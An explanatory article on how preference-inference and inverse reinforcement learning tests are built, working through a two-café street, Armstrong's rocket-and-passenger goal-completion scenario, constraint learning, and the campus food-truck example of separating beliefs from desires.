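# Test scenarios for inferring what people want from what they do

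## How a test of preference inference is built

Preference inference means working out what someone wants by watching what they do. People do it all the time, as when they assume that a colleague who crosses town for one particular lunch counter likes the food. Economists do it with purchase records. Since about 2000, AI researchers have tried to get machines to do it too, mainly because it is hard to write down in advance everything a person wants from a machine. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest real application they know of is in Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters learned from 110 million trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

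That is good evidence that the system serves travellers better. It is much weaker evidence that the 360 million numbers describe what travellers care about, because preferences can't be observed directly and nobody has a list of them to check the numbers against. To test whether a machine infers preferences correctly, a researcher needs a case in which somebody already knows the person's preferences.

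Asking people what they want is an unreliable way to get the correct answers for a test. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, imagine an experiment in which volunteers provide examples of behaviour, each paired with the reward function behind it. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, and it is the usual way to represent what someone wants. The experimenters would have to get the reward functions from either the volunteers' behaviour or their own reports. If they made a wrong assumption about how people act or report, the test's "correct" answers would be wrong and nobody would notice. Chan and colleagues therefore simulate the person. The designer writes down what a simulated person wants, computes how someone with those wants would behave, shows the behaviour to an AI system, and compares the system's conclusion with what was written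 down.

The demonstrator is the simulated person, and the learner is the AI system under test. The true reward is the reward function that the designer gives the demonstrator and hides from the learner.

### A street with two cafés

Most scenarios of this kind are Markov decision processes, which model a world as states, actions, rules for moving between states, and rewards. A simple example is a street of eight squares in a row, numbered 1 to 8 from west to east. A person starts on square 3, two steps from a café on square 1 and five steps from another on square 8.

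The state is the square the person is standing on. A state must include everything that affects what happens next, so if the cafés could close, it would also have to record which ones were open. The actions are a step west and a step east. The rules of movement are certain here, so a step east from square 3 always ends on square 4. In other worlds they are probabilistic, as on an icy pavement where one step in ten goes wrong. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there.

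In this example, the reward is −1 for each step, 10 for arriving at the near café and 16 for arriving at the far café, and the outing ends on arrival. The near café then yields 10 − 2 = 8 in total and the far café 16 − 5 = 11, so this person does best by going to the far one. Designers often build reward functions like this from features, which are measurable aspects of a situation or action. The street has three features (steps taken, arrival at the near café, arrival at the far café), and the reward function adds them up with weights of −1, 10 and 16. The full definition in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also includes a discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones, but this example omits it.

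A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. A trajectory is one sequence of situations and actions, such as square 3, east, square 4, east, and so on up to the café door. A single trajectory shows only part of the policy. With the numbers above, the person would also walk east from square 2, since the far café still yields 16 − 6 = 10 from there and the near one only 9, but an observer who sees only a trajectory starting at square 3 wouldn't see that choice.

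### From a world to a score

The designer first chooses a world. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) point out in *DERAIL* that any Markov decision process will work in principle. A small one is more practical because it allows exact answers. The designer then picks the true reward by hand, as in the street example, or draws it at random from a list.

Next the designer generates the demonstrator's behaviour. Freire and colleagues use a demonstrator who acts perfectly, and in worlds with a limited number of states they compute its policy by value iteration. This method starts with a guess at how much reward the demonstrator can still collect from each state, then uses the guesses to update one another until they stop changing. The best action in each state is the one expected to bring the most reward from then on. Other designers add errors on purpose, so that the demonstrator usually, but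 not always, chooses the better action.

After that the designer decides what the learner gets to see. Normally it gets the layout, the rules of movement and one or more trajectories, and often a list of candidate reward functions with a starting probability for each. The true reward stays hidden. This decision needs care because the same path can mean different things depending on what else the learner knows. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) demonstrates this with human observers in place of the learner. Sixteen people watched a dot move through a maze 17 squares wide and 9 high towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. When a solid wall stood in the way, a dot that went around it might have been heading for goal A or goal B, and people gave the two similar ratings. When the wall had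 a gap, the same path made B much less likely, since a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

Last, the designer compares the learner's answer with the true reward. There are several ways to do this, and they can disagree. The simplest is to measure the final probability the learner assigns to the true reward.

Chan and colleagues' basic test world has ten states and two actions, and each action leads to one of two next states, with random probabilities. Three of the states give a reward when the demonstrator leaves them. Each of these rewards can take four values, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible sets of rewards. The researchers pick one as the true set, let the demonstrator run for 3, 15 or 30 steps, calculate the probability of each of the 64 candidates given what it did, and check how much probability falls on the true one. They repeat this in 20 random worlds. With only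 64 candidates, they can do the inference exactly, so a bad score must come from the behaviour itself or from a wrong assumption about how the demonstrator turns rewards into behaviour, rather than from approximation error.

### Why copying is not enough

A learner could copy what a person does without inferring what they want. The simplest way is behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to recorded pairs of situation and action. On the street, it would learn "from square 3, go east", which works as long as nothing changes. If the two cafés swap premises, the cloned policy still goes east, to the café the person likes less, while a learner that has inferred how much the person values each café goes west.

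Economists face the same divide. In an example from Rawat and Rust, Denmark has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past sales contain little evidence of how buyers would respond to a lower tax. A summary of past behaviour is therefore not much use. Economists who instead estimated what buyers want could compute the effects of tax rates that Denmark had never tried.

Skalse and Abate note that some researchers infer a reward function only as an aid to imitation, and for them it isn't fundamentally important whether the function matches the demonstrator's real intentions. A test of preference inference checks for that match, so a learner that reproduces the walk perfectly on the same street hasn't yet shown that it inferred anything.

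### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that bring more reward, as defined by a reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) poses the reverse problem of finding the reward function from the behaviour of someone who acts optimally. It presents three algorithms, two for a learner that knows the demonstrator's entire policy and one for the more realistic case of a learner that has only a finite set of trajectories.

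Ng and Russell also found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem the field has worked on ever since. Suppose the person on the street never makes a mistake and walks to the far café. Because the far café is 3 steps further, the learner can conclude that it is worth at least 3 more than the near one, but not whether the difference is 4, 6 or 600. A reward function that gives zero to everything also fits, since it makes every walk equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. Computers can find such a function efficiently, but this rule only breaks ties and adds no evidence. In the café example, it would favour 600 over 6, up to whatever limit the designer set.

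Researchers call a preference identifiable if the evidence in the scenario is enough to determine it. The designer can partly control this, for example by varying the distance to the far café. If the person still goes there when it is five steps further than the nearer one, but not when it is seven steps further, then its extra worth to them is between five and seven steps.

The assumption of perfect behaviour has a second problem. People make mistakes, and a learner that rules mistakes out will discard the true reward the first time the demonstrator slips. The usual repair is to assume that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better options more often, with probability rising exponentially in the options' value. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use, slightly simplified, the probability that a person with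 reward function $r$ picks option $c$ is

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

The probability that the person chooses an option is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of β times the option's total reward, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the available options. β is the rationality parameter. When β is zero, every option is equally likely, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best one. At β = 1, an option worth 1 more than its rival is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and an option worth 3 more is about 20 times as likely.

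The formula is older than inverse reinforcement learning. According to Rawat and Rust, McFadden used it for one-off choices in 1973, Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987, and Ramachandran and Amir brought it into inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training AI systems from people's comparisons of their outputs, calls it the standard model of human decision-making. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adapts it to a demonstrator who is still finding out what they like. It puts the demonstrator's current estimate of the reward into the formula and assumes that this estimate approaches the true reward over time.

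There is less agreement about what the randomness represents. Economists usually assume that the person always picks the best option, for reasons the observer can only partly see (perhaps a friend is sitting in the near café today). Ramachandran and Amir treat the randomness as error. The two interpretations give the same probabilities for a single choice but different ones for a sequence, because the person in the economists' account plans for the hidden reasons that will turn up later, while the error-prone person does not plan for future errors.

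*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that the Boltzmann formula is not the only plausible model of noisy choice, and names random-utility models as an alternative. In these models, a person maximises a value that random disturbances have shifted. The objection is right, but the two are more closely related than it suggests. Rawat and Rust show that one standard distribution for the disturbances gives exactly the Boltzmann formula. Whether the disturbances in real people follow that distribution remains open, and economists chose it largely because it makes the calculations easy.

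### What one walk reveals

A learner can use this formula and Bayes' rule to infer what a person wants from a choice. It starts with a probability for each hypothesis about what the person wants, multiplies each by the probability of the observed choice under that hypothesis, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

The learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses about the person on the street. Under hypothesis A, the far café is worth 6 more to them than the near one, as in the true reward above, and under hypothesis B, they value the two equally. Each step reduces the reward by 1, and β is 1.

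The person walks to the far café, which is 3 steps further. Under A the trip is worth 6 − 3 = 3 more than the alternative, and the formula gives it a probability of $e^3/(e^3+1)$, or about 0.95. Under B the trip is worth 3 less, so its probability is about 0.05. The learner's belief in A therefore rises from 0.5 to about 0.95.

Moving the far café to square 5 puts both cafés two steps from the start. If the person chooses the same café again, that choice has probability 0.998 under A and 0.5 under B, so belief in A rises only to 0.998 / (0.998 + 0.5), or about 0.67. The table also shows the result if the person goes to the other café.

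| Layout and choice | Probability under A | Probability under B | Belief in A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far café 3 steps further, person goes there | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Far café 3 steps further, person goes to the near one | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Both equally distant, person goes to the "far" café | 0.998 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Both equally distant, person goes to the other one | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

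So a choice that takes extra effort can carry more information than one that doesn't, because a person who likes both cafés equally has no reason to walk the extra distance but might pick either café when the distances are equal. A more careful demonstrator wouldn't help when the distances are equal. Even if β were infinite, a person with no preference would still pick the "far" café half the time, and the learner's belief in A would stay at two thirds. It would take five such choices in a row to shift that belief further than the single detour did.

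The "can" matters, because the strongest of the four results, in the last row of the table, comes from a choice that required no extra walking. That choice is also rare if A is true. Averaged over what the person might do, the layout with the detour gives the learner about 0.72 bits of information and the equal layout gives about 0.30, where one bit would settle the question. Longer detours don't keep improving the test. If the far café were ten steps further away, a visit would be nearly conclusive, but even a person who fits hypothesis A would make that trip less than twice in a hundred outings.

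These figures treat the outing as one choice between two whole trips. Skalse and Abate apply the formula to each action separately, using the best total the person could still reach after taking it. In the original layout, belief in A then goes to 0.88 after the first step east, 0.96 after the second and 0.97 after the third. The last two steps don't change this belief, because by square 6 the far café is the closer one and a person with no preference would be just as likely to keep going.

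Young children also seem to allow for the effort a choice takes when they infer preferences. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The children concluded that the puppet preferred crackers, even though it had chosen each snack equally often. On the street, a visit to the near café is likewise weak evidence that the person prefers it. If the learner gave even odds to "likes both equally" and "values the near café 6 more", seeing the person take the shorter walk would raise the probability of the second hypothesis only from 0.50 to 0.51.

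The street has most of the simplifications usual in these tests. The learner knows the layout and the rules of the world. The demonstrator has only a few possible actions, and their preferences stay fixed. The demonstrator is simulated and fairly competent, and is the only person whose wants the learner has to work out.

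## The rocket and its passenger: filling in a partly stated goal

In the scenario with two cafés on a street, nobody tells the learner what the person wants. People who use an AI usually tell it part of what they want, but they leave out most of what they care about. For example, someone who asks a taxi driver to hurry to the airport doesn't add that they also want to get there safely.

In January 2016 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a test scenario around this gap and posted it on the discussion forum LessWrong as *Goal completion*. The term means giving an AI part of a goal and having it infer the missing parts from what people do. One reader asked whether this describes giving an AI any goal, since nobody can spell out every assumption behind one. Armstrong agreed that in a sense it does, and said he was trying to automate the process.

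### The linear rocket

An AI must take a passenger by rocket to a space station. The world is a line of squares. The rocket starts at rest on square 0, and the station can be anywhere up to square 249,999. Each turn, the AI picks a whole-number acceleration from −3 to 3. The rocket moves by its current velocity, and the acceleration then changes that velocity, so a rocket at rest doesn't move on its first turn. There is no friction. The trip ends when the rocket is on the station's square with zero velocity, so the AI has to brake as well as accelerate.

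The state consists of the rocket's position, its velocity, whether the passenger is alive, and whether some dice are still attached to the windscreen. An acceleration of 3 in either direction kills the passenger. The dice fly off if the rocket overshoots the station.

The learner has all of these rules, including which accelerations are fatal. It also has a stated reward of −1 per turn, which encourages it to arrive quickly, and recordings of human pilots who fly perfectly. The true reward also subtracts 10 for each acceleration of ±2 while the passenger is alive, because such accelerations are uncomfortable, and subtracts 1000 once if the passenger dies.

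Armstrong built three difficulties into this scenario. The passenger survives every recorded trip, so survival never varies in the demonstrations, although it matters more than anything else. The dice also stay attached on every trip, but they don't matter at all. Discomfort has no variable in the state, so the learner has to discover it only from the accelerations the pilots choose.

He hoped for reasoning like this. The stated goal implies that ±3 is the best way to fly, yet no pilot uses it. The rules show that ±3 kills the passenger, so there is probably a penalty for the death. No pilot uses ±2 either, and ±2 leads to no unusual state, so the penalty must be for the acceleration itself.

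The inference about death is weaker than it looks, because accelerations of ±3 and death always occur together in this world. The recordings therefore fit a pilot who doesn't mind death but hates those accelerations just as well as they fit a normal person. The learner needs a prior assumption that people tend to care whether passengers live, and the scenario doesn't supply one.

### What the pilot's trip proves

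Suppose the station is on square 36. The pilot accelerates by 1 for six turns, which covers 15 squares, and then brakes by 1 for six turns, which covers the other 21. The trip takes 12 turns. Accelerating and braking harder would be quicker, as the table shows for this station and for one on square 37.

| Accelerations used | Fewest turns to square 36 | Fewest turns to square 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Only 0 and ±1 (the pilot's choice) | 12 | 13 |
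| At most one of ±2 | 12 | 12 |
| At most two of ±2 | 11 | 11 |
| At most three of ±2 | 10 | 10 |
| Any, including ±3 | 7 | 8 |

Because the pilot flies perfectly, every quicker trip the pilot passed up must carry a hidden penalty at least as large as the time it would have saved. The lethal trip to square 36 would have saved 5 turns, so the demonstration shows only that death is at least as bad as a delay of 5 turns, while the true figure is 1000.

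A longer track gives better evidence because the time saved grows with the square root of the distance (it is roughly 0.85 times that root). On the longest track Armstrong permits, the pilot takes 1000 turns and the lethal trip takes 578, so the bound rises to 422. He capped the distance so that no gentle trip takes more than 1000 turns, which guarantees that killing the passenger is never worthwhile. He also noted that the cap is lower than necessary, and that constant accelerations of 3 would become the correct solution on a huge track. With his penalties, that happens at about 1.4 million squares. A track just short of that length could give a bound of nearly 1000, because the time saved would almost justify killing the passenger.

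Armstrong took this to mean that even his "true reward" didn't fully encode what people want. A reader suggested a penalty of 1000 for every turn on which the passenger is dead. Armstrong objected that an AI would then be penalized forever for an accident. The reader proposed ending the penalty when the rocket docks, and pointed out that a similar-looking rule, a reward of 1000 for every turn on which the passenger is alive and the rocket has not yet docked, would lead the AI never to dock. The test uses the true reward as its answer key, so it is a little worrying that a reward with three numbers needed this much correction.

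The evidence about discomfort is weaker still. At square 36, a single acceleration of ±2 saves no time, but three of them save 2 turns, so each must be at least as bad as a delay of two thirds of a turn. At square 37, a single one saves a whole turn, so this lower bound rises to 1 turn.

However many perfect flights the learner watches, on any track, it can't tell a pilot who sets the penalty for discomfort at 10 from one who sets it at 1.01, because both avoid accelerations of ±2 and fly exactly the same trips. This follows from Armstrong's proof that ±2 is never worth using, which he needed only to show that a pilot with a penalty of 10 will avoid it. In any trip that uses ±2, each such acceleration can be replaced with two of ±1. Each replacement adds one turn, and the new trip goes further than the old one. A gentle trip to the station can't take longer than a gentle trip past it, so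 the pilot can reach the station gently with at most one extra turn for each acceleration replaced. Ten hard accelerations therefore never save more than ten turns, and a penalty of 1.01 for each is enough to make them not worth using.

### Why the passenger leaves a trace and the dice don't

Armstrong asked whether an AI could tell that survival matters and the dice don't, when neither ever changes in the recordings. A reader answered with an idea from the mathematics of optimisation. A constraint is binding if removing it would improve the best plan, and its shadow price is how much the plan would improve if the limit were relaxed by one unit. The reader's example was a shopper looking for the cheapest diet that contains enough of every nutrient. If that diet contains only just enough protein, a lower protein requirement would save money, so protein has a shadow price. Lowering the iron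 requirement would save nothing if the diet already contains far more iron than required.

Keeping the passenger alive added 5 turns to the pilot's trip to square 36. Keeping the dice added none, because overshooting the station and coming back is never quicker. A learner that knows the rules can compute both figures and infer that the pilot gave up turns for the passenger but not for the dice.

That answers only half of Armstrong's question, though. The learner has evidence that survival matters, but none that the dice don't. A pilot who valued the dice above everything else would have flown the same 12 turns. If the learner ignores the dice, it will be right, but only because ignoring anything the pilot makes no visible sacrifice for happens to be correct here. If Armstrong had replaced the dice with a second passenger who falls out when the rocket overshoots, the recordings would have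 been identical.

The reader sensibly suggested that the AI could tell people it seems to have found an unstated penalty for accelerating by more than 1. It could then give the smallest penalty that would explain the flights, and ask whether the penalty is real or the pilots just hadn't thought of accelerating harder.

When he posted the scenario, Armstrong asked readers whether anyone had already written algorithms for this. Robotics researchers soon worked on nearly the same problem, apparently independently. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assume that the learner knows what the demonstrator is trying to minimise but not which regions are off limits. If the demonstrator passed up a route that was better by that measure, the route must break some hidden rule. Their method therefore generates these better routes and uses them to work out which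 squares could be forbidden. In one example, the demonstrator avoids a U-shaped region on a grid of 25 squares, so there are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible sets of forbidden squares. After four demonstrations, eliminating every set that includes a square the demonstrator crossed leaves 256 possibilities. Using the better routes as well leaves 3. No further evidence can distinguish between these three, because every better route through one of the two doubtful squares also goes through the other.

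Chou and colleagues also prove a general limit that resembles the rocket's. If a robot moves at most a certain distance in each step, demonstrations can establish with certainty that points in the forbidden region are off limits only if they lie within that distance of its boundary.

Their method doesn't identify the most likely of the remaining explanations. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them. They apply the Boltzmann formula to whole trips, using only the known reward, and look for the rule that would forbid the largest share of the expected trips without forbidding any that the demonstrator made. If β is high enough to make aimless wandering rare, a ban on ±3 ranks high because it removes the quickest and therefore most probable trips. A ban on losing the dice removes only trips that overshoot, so it ranks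 low. Scobee and Sastry tested the method on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle. For the second test, they learned the ordinary reward from people crossing the empty space, then used later recordings to detect the obstacle.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) includes the shadow prices explicitly in its equations, as a multiplier for each moment of the demonstration. The multiplier must be zero whenever the demonstrator is safely inside the permitted region and can be positive only at its edge. The method also learns a model of how the robot moves and uses it to simulate small changes to the demonstration that would have earned more reward. It treats these as examples of what the hidden rule forbids, so it needs no unsafe demonstrations. On simulated robots,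 the learned rules were safer than those from the best earlier methods that learn from fixed recordings, and the method needed less data.

These methods are for finding absolute bans, which suits a car that must never hit anyone but suits the rocket less well. A learner that uses them would put discomfort and death in the same category, although death is 100 times worse than discomfort in the true reward.

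### The circular rocket and the missing feature

Armstrong's second *Goal completion* post, published five days after the first, turns to algorithms and simplifies the world so that a computer can handle it. The state no longer includes the dice or the passenger's survival. With 100 positions in a circle and 100 possible velocities, there are 10,000 states, and seven possible accelerations bring the number of state-action pairs to 70,000. The rocket starts at rest, 36 squares from the station. Each acceleration of ±2 still carries a penalty of 10, but every acceleration of ±3 now carries a penalty of 1000, because the rocket has several passengers and each such acceleration kills some of them.

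Armstrong writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, like the reward on the street with two cafés:

$$R(s,a) = w \cdot \varphi(s,a), \qquad w = \tfrac{1}{1012}\,(1,\,-1,\,-10,\,-1000)$$

The first feature equals 1 when the rocket has docked, the second equals 1 on every turn, the third when the acceleration is ±2 and the fourth when it is ±3. Dividing by 1012 makes the sizes of the weights add up to 1. The first two weights cancel once the rocket has docked, so the AI receives a penalty for each turn of travel and none afterwards.

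With a reward of this form, the learner can summarise any policy, or way of flying, by its feature totals, meaning how much of each feature it collects over time, with later turns counting for less. Two policies with the same feature totals earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. The standard algorithm, which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004, uses this. It builds a list of policies, each the best for some set of weights, until a mixture of them matches the demonstrator's totals. The learner can then do as well as the demonstrator without working out the true weights.

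If the learner knows all four features and someone has told it the first two weights, completing the goal is trivial, because the algorithm runs as usual with some of the answers filled in. It still can't work out the weight of ±2 relative to that of ±3, because the pilot uses neither. Armstrong thinks a partial goal is most useful in cases like this, where people can state a trade-off that behaviour doesn't reveal. Actuaries, for example, may have worked out how injury compares with death. A stated figure also helps when behaviour is inconsistent. If people have told the AI what value they put on a life, and then seem to act on a slightly higher value one day and a lower one the next, the AI can treat the variation as noise.

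The interesting case is a learner that lacks one of the features. For simplicity, Armstrong removes ±3 and gives the learner only the features for being docked and for time passing, so it has no feature for hard acceleration.

This learner calculates that the best policy is to fly at ±2 and dock in 9 turns, but the pilot takes 12. No policy that is optimal under the stated goal matches the pilot's feature totals. Armstrong then lets the learner also consider the opposite reward, under which time spent travelling is good and docking is bad, so the best policy is never to dock. The algorithm can now match the pilot's totals exactly on average, but the resulting policy is useless. The learner makes a single random draw at the start to decide whether to race to the station or stay away forever. If each turn counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the chance of racing is 0.9³, or about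 73 percent. The two known features cannot distinguish this policy from docking gently every time.

More data doesn't help. Armstrong imagines a cosmic wind that gives the rocket a random position and velocity at the start of each trip, so the learner sees what the pilot does in far more states. The learner can still match the feature totals with a mixture of racing and staying away. So this failure differs from the one on the linear track, where the learner had the right kind of goal but couldn't determine the number for discomfort.

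The learner therefore has to guess a new feature. It could try a separate one for each of the 50,000 remaining pairs of state and action. This would eventually reproduce the pilot's behaviour, but only as a list of moves that could go badly wrong anywhere else. Armstrong wants the learner to start with a short list of plausible candidates, which could come from a person, a prior probability over features or a neural network. The learner then ranks the candidates by how well they distinguish the pilot's behaviour from that of its own failed mixture, adds the best one, recalculates, and repeats until the two policies agree.

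In the rocket world, the natural candidates are features that depend only on the state or only on the action. Three of these separate the pilot from the mixture well: "acceleration is +2 or −2", "acceleration is +2", and "acceleration is −2". The first gives the right answer immediately, but it may not be an obvious guess, depending on how the learner represents its actions. If the learner picks "+2" instead, the new policy speeds up gently, brakes hard, and docks in 11 turns. That still isn't 12, so the learner repeats the process and adds "−2". It now flies correctly in this world, but it has two separate penalties. It can't determine their sizes and has no reason to think they are equal.

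Armstrong suggests treating that looseness as a sign that the learner has more features than its evidence can support. If the weights can vary a lot without changing the behaviour, the learner should ask people to review the new features before relying on them.

### Negative and extreme examples

One way to get more evidence is to show the learner what not to do. Such examples are harder to interpret than they seem, because every good trip already implies that the many choices the pilot could have made but didn't were bad. Armstrong points out that when people say "don't do this", they rarely pick something trivial, such as driving at 79.99 km/h when 80 would be right, or the worst thing imaginable. He concludes that a negative example normally shows an action that somebody might well choose, by mistake or on purpose, and that is much worse than the other likely choices.

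The learner can add such an action to the set that its new feature must separate from the pilot's behaviour. If the learner would have avoided the action anyway, the example teaches it nothing about this world, though the example may matter in another. A recording of ±3 with the label "don't" would at least suggest that ±3 deserves more attention than ±2. It wouldn't show whether death is 2 times or 100 times worse than discomfort.

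A reader commenting on the first post raised another problem, with using recordings of real disasters. A human pilot who accelerates by 3 dies and never docks, so the rocket drifts on and collects −1 every turn forever. A learner could conclude that accelerating by ±3 is bad because it makes rockets miss the station, and never connect the penalty with the pilot's death. Armstrong replied that his recordings contain only perfect flights, but that doesn't solve the problem for recordings that include disasters.

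Extreme examples, which are good decisions made in unusual circumstances, look more promising. Armstrong's example is a rocket rushing to deliver desperately needed medical supplies. He mentions such examples only briefly, but the linear rocket shows how much they could add. Suppose the station is on square 37 and the learner knows how urgent each cargo is. When the cargo sets the penalty for each turn of delay at 8, the pilot still flies gently, although each hard acceleration would have saved a turn. The penalty for discomfort must therefore be at least 8. When the cargo raises the delay penalty to 12, the pilot uses three hard accelerations and docks in 10 turns, so the discomfort penalty is at most 12. These two trips place the true value of 10 between 8 and 12, which no number of ordinary trips could do.

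The second trip also gives a lower bound on the penalty for death. Even in that hurry, the pilot didn't use ±3 to arrive 2 turns sooner, which would have saved 24 in delay and at least 24 in discomfort. The penalty for death must therefore be at least 48, four times the largest possible penalty for a hard acceleration. This is like moving the café further away, but it varies urgency instead of distance. It works only if the learner knows how urgent the trip is, and if the emergency doesn't change how much the pilot minds discomfort.

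*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) relies on similar variety but doesn't assume that the learner knows each demonstrator's reward. In its driving example, the demonstrators have different routes and preferences, but all keep their distance from other cars and stay in lane. The learner looks for the rules they share and must then follow them while pursuing a new reward.

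### Is it a new problem?

In the comments on *Goal completion*, one reader argued that Armstrong had described ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with an added hint, a preliminary reward function that is wrong. The reader thought it more natural to treat what people say as evidence about what they want, just like what they do. Armstrong agreed that this would be right for an AI with extreme computing power, but said he wanted to see whether his approach could help less powerful ones. The reader answered that this is a claim about how well existing algorithms perform, so Armstrong needed to show that they fail in practice and that his change improves them.

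I*t is hard to fault* that rejoinder.

Neither post reports an experiment. The second shows a standard algorithm failing because a feature is missing, but that can happen whether or not anyone has stated part of the goal. The later work on hidden constraints comes closer to meeting the reader's demand, since Zhang and colleagues compare their method with existing ones.

Another reader doubted that the hint is useful without an assumption about how it relates to the true reward. The learner can't rule out that the hidden part of the reward includes +2 for every turn, which would turn the stated −1 into +1 and make delay desirable. The bounds of 5 turns for death and 1 for discomfort assume that it doesn't. The reader proposed assuming that the stated reward is roughly right in the situations people had in mind when they wrote it. For example, "one point per paper clip" is a reasonable goal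 for a paper clip factory as people normally imagine one. Armstrong agreed and said he hoped to build up to this in the model.

### The checklist

Another objection is that an AI might copy human habits that serve no purpose. One reader imagined human pilots who spend 10 turns on a paper checklist before they set off, and asked whether an AI that could do all the checks in one turn would still sit still for 10 because the humans did.

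The reasoning that revealed the penalty for death also implies a penalty for leaving early. Leaving at once would save 10 turns, and no pilot does it, so the penalty must be at least 10. In the same recordings, the pilots' route to square 36 shows only that the penalty for death is at least 5. The learner would have stronger evidence that the checklist matters than that the passenger's life does.

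Armstrong replied that telling such things apart was the next step, once an AI could copy people correctly. When the reader called this a very big problem, he agreed, but thought the result might be tolerable. An AI that mistakes some human biases for values will waste a lot of effort, but he suspected that this is less terrible than the alternatives and admitted that the point needed more analysis. The checklist example fits his view, since the checklist only takes time. His view is less clearly right for a habit that harms somebody.

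Armstrong had listed human bias and error among the "subtleties" he would add later. The reader who had explained shadow prices objected that they were central to the problem, and the numbers support this. Suppose the learner knows only that the pilot's trip is at most 10 percent worse than the best possible one, an allowance like the one Chou and colleagues make for imperfect demonstrators. At square 36, the bound on death then falls from 5 turns to 3.9, and the bound on discomfort from 0.67 to 0.38. Armstrong gave the pilot noise, errors and biases in a later *Goal completion* post.

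### What the model leaves out

A commenter on the circular version listed several of its simplifications and suspected there were others. The learner is given the kinds of thing the reward can depend on. It has a short list of actions with simple consequences, the future is simple as long as things go right, and the reward function is very simple. The commenter suggested relaxing some of these simplifications. With only a few trajectories to learn from, there is probably little point in making the learner learn the rules of the world as well, but those rules could be more complicated than a rocket moving between 100 spots.

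The list of simplifications omits the assumption that the pilot knows exactly what every acceleration does. A pilot who didn't mind discomfort but wrongly believed that ±2 was fatal would fly the same gentle 12 turns to square 36. The learner would then wrongly infer that the pilot dislikes hard acceleration.

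## The campus food trucks: separating what someone wants from what they believe

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) describes a scenario where an observer can sometimes separate what someone wants from what they believe, which an observer can't do for a pilot using the rocket's recordings. A student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot. A building hides the far spot, which might hold either of the other trucks or nothing. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back, and eats at the Korean one.

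People who watch this infer that he likes Mexican food best, although the Mexican truck never appears. They also infer that when he set out, he believed the truck was probably behind the building.

### Why turning back points to an absent truck

The student walks past the Korean truck, which shows that he hopes for something better, either Lebanese or Mexican food. He then finds the Lebanese truck and rejects it, which leaves only Mexican.

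Some invented distances show how strong this evidence is. Suppose each step a student walks lowers the value of a meal by 1 unit. The Korean truck is 3 steps from the office, the corner where the far spot comes into view is 5 steps past that truck, and the far spot is 3 steps past the corner. From the corner, the Lebanese truck in the far spot is 2 steps closer than the Korean one, so a student who turns back must value Korean food at least 2 units more than Lebanese.

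The decision to look behind the building depends on belief as well as desire. If the Mexican truck is there, the student walks 8 steps more than he would have to the Korean truck. If it isn't, he comes back and has walked 10 extra steps for nothing. Let *p* be the probability he gives to finding the Mexican truck, and *M* and *K* the worth of Mexican and Korean food to him. Looking is worthwhile only if

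$$M - K > \frac{10}{p} - 2$$

To take this path, a student who is certain of finding the Mexican truck must value it at least 8 more than the Korean one. The difference must be at least 18 if he thinks the chance of finding it is one in two, and at least 98 if he thinks it is one in ten. So the path shows that he prefers the Mexican truck, but a mild preference with high confidence of finding it explains the path as well as a strong preference with low confidence.

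Other paths settle less:

| What the student does | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the Korean truck | Looking further wasn't worth the walk | Whether he likes Korean best or had little hope of finding his favourite |
| Looks, sees the Lebanese truck, eats there | He probably prefers Lebanese to Korean | How Mexican compares with either |
| Looks, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back | He prefers Mexican to Korean, and Korean to Lebanese | How far hope, rather than liking, drew him on |
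| Looks, finds the far spot empty, turns back | He prefers Lebanese or Mexican to Korean | Which of the two he hoped for |

A learner that ignores beliefs assumes that the student knows where every truck is. A student who knew that would waste ten steps by going around the building and back, so the learner has to treat those steps as errors. It also learns nothing about whether he likes Mexican food, since a truck he knew was absent couldn't affect his route. Its only remaining evidence is that he ate Korean food, so if it had to fetch his lunch on a day when the Mexican truck came, it would probably bring him the wrong food.

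### Inferring beliefs and desires together

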